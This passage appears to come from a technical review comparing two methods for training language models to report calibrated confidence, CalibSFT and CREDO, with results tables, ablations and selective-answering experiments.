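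**Balanced sampling.** Many questions are so easy or so hard that all 50 responses are right or all 50 are wrong, and 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. Training on them directly would replace a cluster at the top of the scale with clusters at both ends. Wang and colleagues therefore took the same number of responses, 349, for each of the 100 possible targets. After supervised training on the balanced set, 14% of stated values lay at the extremes, compared with 76% after training on the raw set. The balanced model had a slightly better ECE (0.142 against 0.164) but a slightly worse AUROC (0.799 against 0.817), so the case for balancing depends on whether it improves the RL that follows. They did not compare RL runs that started from the two models.

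The training data must include wrong responses, because only they have low confidence targets. But ordinary supervised training would also make the model more likely to reproduce their mistakes. CalibSFT avoids this by splitting the training loss into one part for the reasoning and answer and another for the confidence. Right responses contribute to both parts, while wrong responses contribute only to the confidence part, with their reasoning and answer used as context. The two parts have equal weight, so the long reasoning text does not outweigh the few confidence tokens.

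Giving the parts equal weight mattered more for calibration than protecting the model from wrong reasoning. Counting every token equally gave an ECE of 0.277 on mathematics. Giving the parts equal weight but still training on the wrong reasoning gave 0.169, and CalibSFT gave 0.142. Accuracy was 58.5% in all three cases, so imitating wrong reasoning did not measurably harm the answers in this test.

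Wang and colleagues describe the compute required as small because the supervised training took only 8.8 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for RLCR. Sampling the 50 responses per question took another 147 GPU-hours, so the whole procedure uses more than twice as much compute as RLCR alone, although other methods can reuse the same responses. With 10 responses per question, sampling took about 32 GPU-hours.

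### CREDO: confidence from two token probabilities

Fan and colleagues argue that no reward can fix the problem as long as the model samples its confidence as text. In CREDO, the model solves the problem, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and then writes one of two special tokens that mean "high" and "low". The prompt tells it to choose "high" if the answer is more likely right than wrong. The confidence is the relative probability of the "high" token:

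$$c = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}$$

If the model gives "high" a probability of 0.60 and "low" 0.20, its confidence is 0.75, whichever token it then writes. The value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

This confidence value is a smooth function of the model's weights, so training can adjust it by ordinary regression. Suppose two of eight responses to a question are right. As in DCPO, the target averages the group's accuracy, 0.25, with the response's own outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The target is therefore 0.625 for a right response and 0.125 for a wrong one. If the model's confidence in a wrong response is 0.9, the squared error is (0.9 − 0.125)², and its derivative gives the direction and size of the correction. By contrast, a poor reward for a written "90%" would show only that 90% was bad, and the model would have to write other values to find a better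 one.

Regression also corrects confidence slowly when the model is nearly certain, because its derivative contains the factor $c(1-c)$, which is 0.09 at a confidence of 0.9 but about 0.01 at 0.99. The mixed target still pulls confidence toward the question's success rate. For an answer with a 90% chance of being right on a question the model solves half the time, CREDO's loss is lowest at a confidence of about 73%, and CREDO has no later RL stage to correct this.

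CREDO also uses the model's confidence to train the answers. A confident mistake or a low-confidence success counts for more in the RL update than an outcome that matched its confidence. Without this weighting, accuracy on mathematics was 72.1% instead of 75.3% in a single run.

The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time, again with one run each. Keeping the two tokens but training them through the reward raised ECE on mathematics from 0.094 to 0.262. Keeping the regression but applying it to the probabilities of written digits gave 0.251, so the gain needed both the tokens and the regression. A simpler alternative, which trained a separate output layer to predict correctness on top of an ordinary correctness-only model, also did well on mathematics. It reached an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902, against CREDO's AUROC of 0.933. On code it was clearly worse, with an ECE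 of 0.125 against 0.052.

### What is lost without a written number

A person reading a CREDO response sees only "high" or "low". To get the number, a program needs the token probabilities, which many commercial models do not return. If the confidence is 0.75 and the model samples normally, it has a one-in-four chance of writing "low" after the same answer and analysis. Neither a person nor another model can recover the 0.75 from the text alone. A developer who controls the model can print the number beside the answer with almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed the probabilities. Readers also still have the written analysis of doubts.

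Confidence can be read from the probabilities of ordinary digits, without special tokens. When Fan and colleagues averaged over the digits a model might have written, AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.831 to 0.852 for RLCR and from 0.848 to 0.858 for DCPO, while ECE hardly changed for RLCR. Wang and colleagues tried a similar reading on their RLCR model after CalibSFT, and AUROC rose from 0.863 to 0.877 while ECE worsened from 0.086 to 0.101. A written number therefore loses some information, but the loss is much smaller than CREDO's lead over RLCR and DCPO, so most of that lead must come from CREDO's training.

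### Results on mathematics and on other questions

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with five confidence-aware methods, each with and without CalibSFT. The methods were RLCR, DCPO, the method from *Rewarding Doubt*, CoCA, which has the model state its confidence before the answer, and C3RL, which uses whole numbers from 0 to 9 for confidence. The table shows averages over the same eight mathematics sets and eight general sets that they used to test correctness-only RL.

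| Method | Math ECE: alone | Math ECE: after CalibSFT | General ECE: alone | General ECE: after CalibSFT | General AUROC: alone | General AUROC: after CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 | 0.694 | 0.713 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.240 | 0.189 | 0.699 | 0.739 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.241 | 0.189 | 0.668 | 0.712 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.324 | 0.173 | 0.681 | 0.728 |
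| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.144 | 0.480 | 0.174 | 0.622 | 0.630 |

CalibSFT spreads out the stated confidence values. With it, the three most common values make up 21% of RLCR's responses on mathematics, down from 68%. As a result, confidence follows difficulty better, with means of at least 86% on MATH-500 and at most 64% on MinervaMath. CalibSFT also lowers RLCR's ECE on both mathematics and the general sets, but calibration still carries over poorly from mathematics to the general sets. Without CalibSFT, ECE is more than twice as high on the general sets as on mathematics, and a similar gap remains with it.

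On factual questions, CalibSFT improves calibration mainly by lowering confidence overall. On NQOpen, a set of short factual questions, adding CalibSFT cut RLCR's ECE from 0.524 to 0.309 and its mean confidence from about 76% to at most 55%, while its accuracy stayed at 23% to 24%. On PopQA and TriviaQA, ECE also fell, but AUROC changed by at most 0.004. Almost three-quarters of RLCR's average AUROC gain on the general sets came from the reading-comprehension test DROP. The gains for *Rewarding Doubt*, CoCA and DCPO were spread more evenly, and DCPO's AUROC rose on seven of the eight sets. C3RL's rose on only four, and its largest gain was also on DROP.

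Lowering a model's confidence can leave it underconfident on easy questions. After CalibSFT alone, the model got 94.6% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K right with an ECE of 0.306, so its mean confidence was at most about 75%. RLCR training then brought the ECE down to 0.028. This correction is less likely on unfamiliar easy questions. On DROP, where DCPO got over 80% right, its ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.136 with CalibSFT, even though its AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.759. Across all methods and test sets, CalibSFT lowered ECE in 61 of 80 comparisons.

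Accuracy rose slightly on average, by 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 on the general sets. Much of the general gain came from LiveBench's puzzles, where RLCR raised accuracy from 31.8% to 42.3%, still below the untrained model's 52.9%.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics or on code and tested each model on both, with three runs per method.

| Trained on | Tested on | RLCR: accuracy | ECE | DCPO: accuracy | ECE | CREDO: accuracy | ECE |
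|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 68.2% | 0.159 | 72.2% | 0.217 | 75.2% | 0.103 |
| Code | Code | 55.3% | 0.075 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 60.0% | 0.064 |
| Code | Mathematics | 51.5% | 0.170 | 54.8% | 0.205 | 56.0% | 0.117 |
| Mathematics | Code | 50.2% | 0.228 | 50.8% | 0.330 | 50.4% | 0.138 |

CREDO has the lowest ECE in every row. In the second row, its lead over RLCR is smaller than the variation between runs. The last row is better evidence that its calibration transfers, because accuracy there is nearly equal across the methods. But the test is narrower than Wang and colleagues' test because it includes no factual questions, on which confidence-aware training works least well.

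### How far to trust the comparisons

In their main experiments, both teams trained the same 8-billion-parameter model and compared their own method with baselines they had also trained. DCPO, one of these baselines, had an ECE of 0.104 on the 2026 AIME problems in Wang and colleagues' runs and 0.379 in Fan and colleagues' runs. On mathematics as a whole, DCPO had a lower ECE than RLCR in one paper and a higher one in the other. As with the correctness-only runs, these differences could come from the teams' different prompts, training algorithms or numbers of training questions.

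Neither paper tests the other's remedy. On the four mathematics test sets they share, ECE ranged from 0.039 to 0.143 for RLCR after CalibSFT and from 0.051 to 0.171 for CREDO. Given how far apart the DCPO results are, this small difference does not show which remedy is better.

Part of CREDO's lead may also come from tuning to the test questions. Fan and colleagues varied three of its coefficients and reported the effect on the test sets, and the values they adopted gave the highest accuracy each time. They may have chosen those values based on these results.

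Smaller tests on other models gave similar results. With Gemma4-E2B, CalibSFT lowered RLCR's average ECE from 0.234 to 0.125 over six test sets. CREDO also had the lowest ECE on mathematics with the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, in one run each. When Wang and colleagues repeated RLCR and DCPO with three random seeds, CalibSFT's advantage was much larger than the differences between runs.

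### Using confidence to decide which answers to keep

Clustering limits selective answering. If a model gives the same top value to half of its answers, no threshold can select only the best third. DCPO had this problem on code, where its stated values allowed only 10 different thresholds, compared with 932 for CREDO.

In CREDO's results on mathematics, about 850 of every 1,000 answers to the test questions are right. If a user sets the threshold to keep the most confident 80% of answers, 96.2% of the 800 kept are right, which leaves about 30 mistakes. The 200 answers set aside include about 120 mistakes, four-fifths of the total, and about 80 right answers. With RLCR, the same procedure keeps 800 answers of which 91.0% are right, which leaves about 72 mistakes. Part of CREDO's advantage is that it makes fewer mistakes before any answers are set aside.

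CREDO's advantage is smaller on code. Among the most confident 80% of answers, 68.6% of CREDO's and 67.9% of DCPO's are right, a statistical tie. When only a small share of the most confident answers is kept, RLCR has the lowest error.

Wang and colleagues set a stricter task that required a statistical guarantee for the threshold. They used half of the questions to find the lowest threshold at which they could be 95% sure that the error rate among accepted answers was within a limit, then tested it on the other half. On mathematics with a 10% limit, the RLCR model could answer 31% of the questions before CalibSFT and 63% after. A model that ranked every right answer above every wrong one could have answered 82%.

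They also used confidence to decide which mathematics questions to pass to a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Flash. To lose at most 2 points of accuracy compared with passing on every question, the DCPO model had to pass on 83% of them before CalibSFT and 33% after. For RLCR, the share fell from 46% to 39%.

Without CalibSFT, no threshold met even a 20% error limit on the general questions for any of the five methods, so the models could answer none of them. After CalibSFT, they could answer between 17% and 23% of the questions, while perfect ranking would have allowed about 55%.
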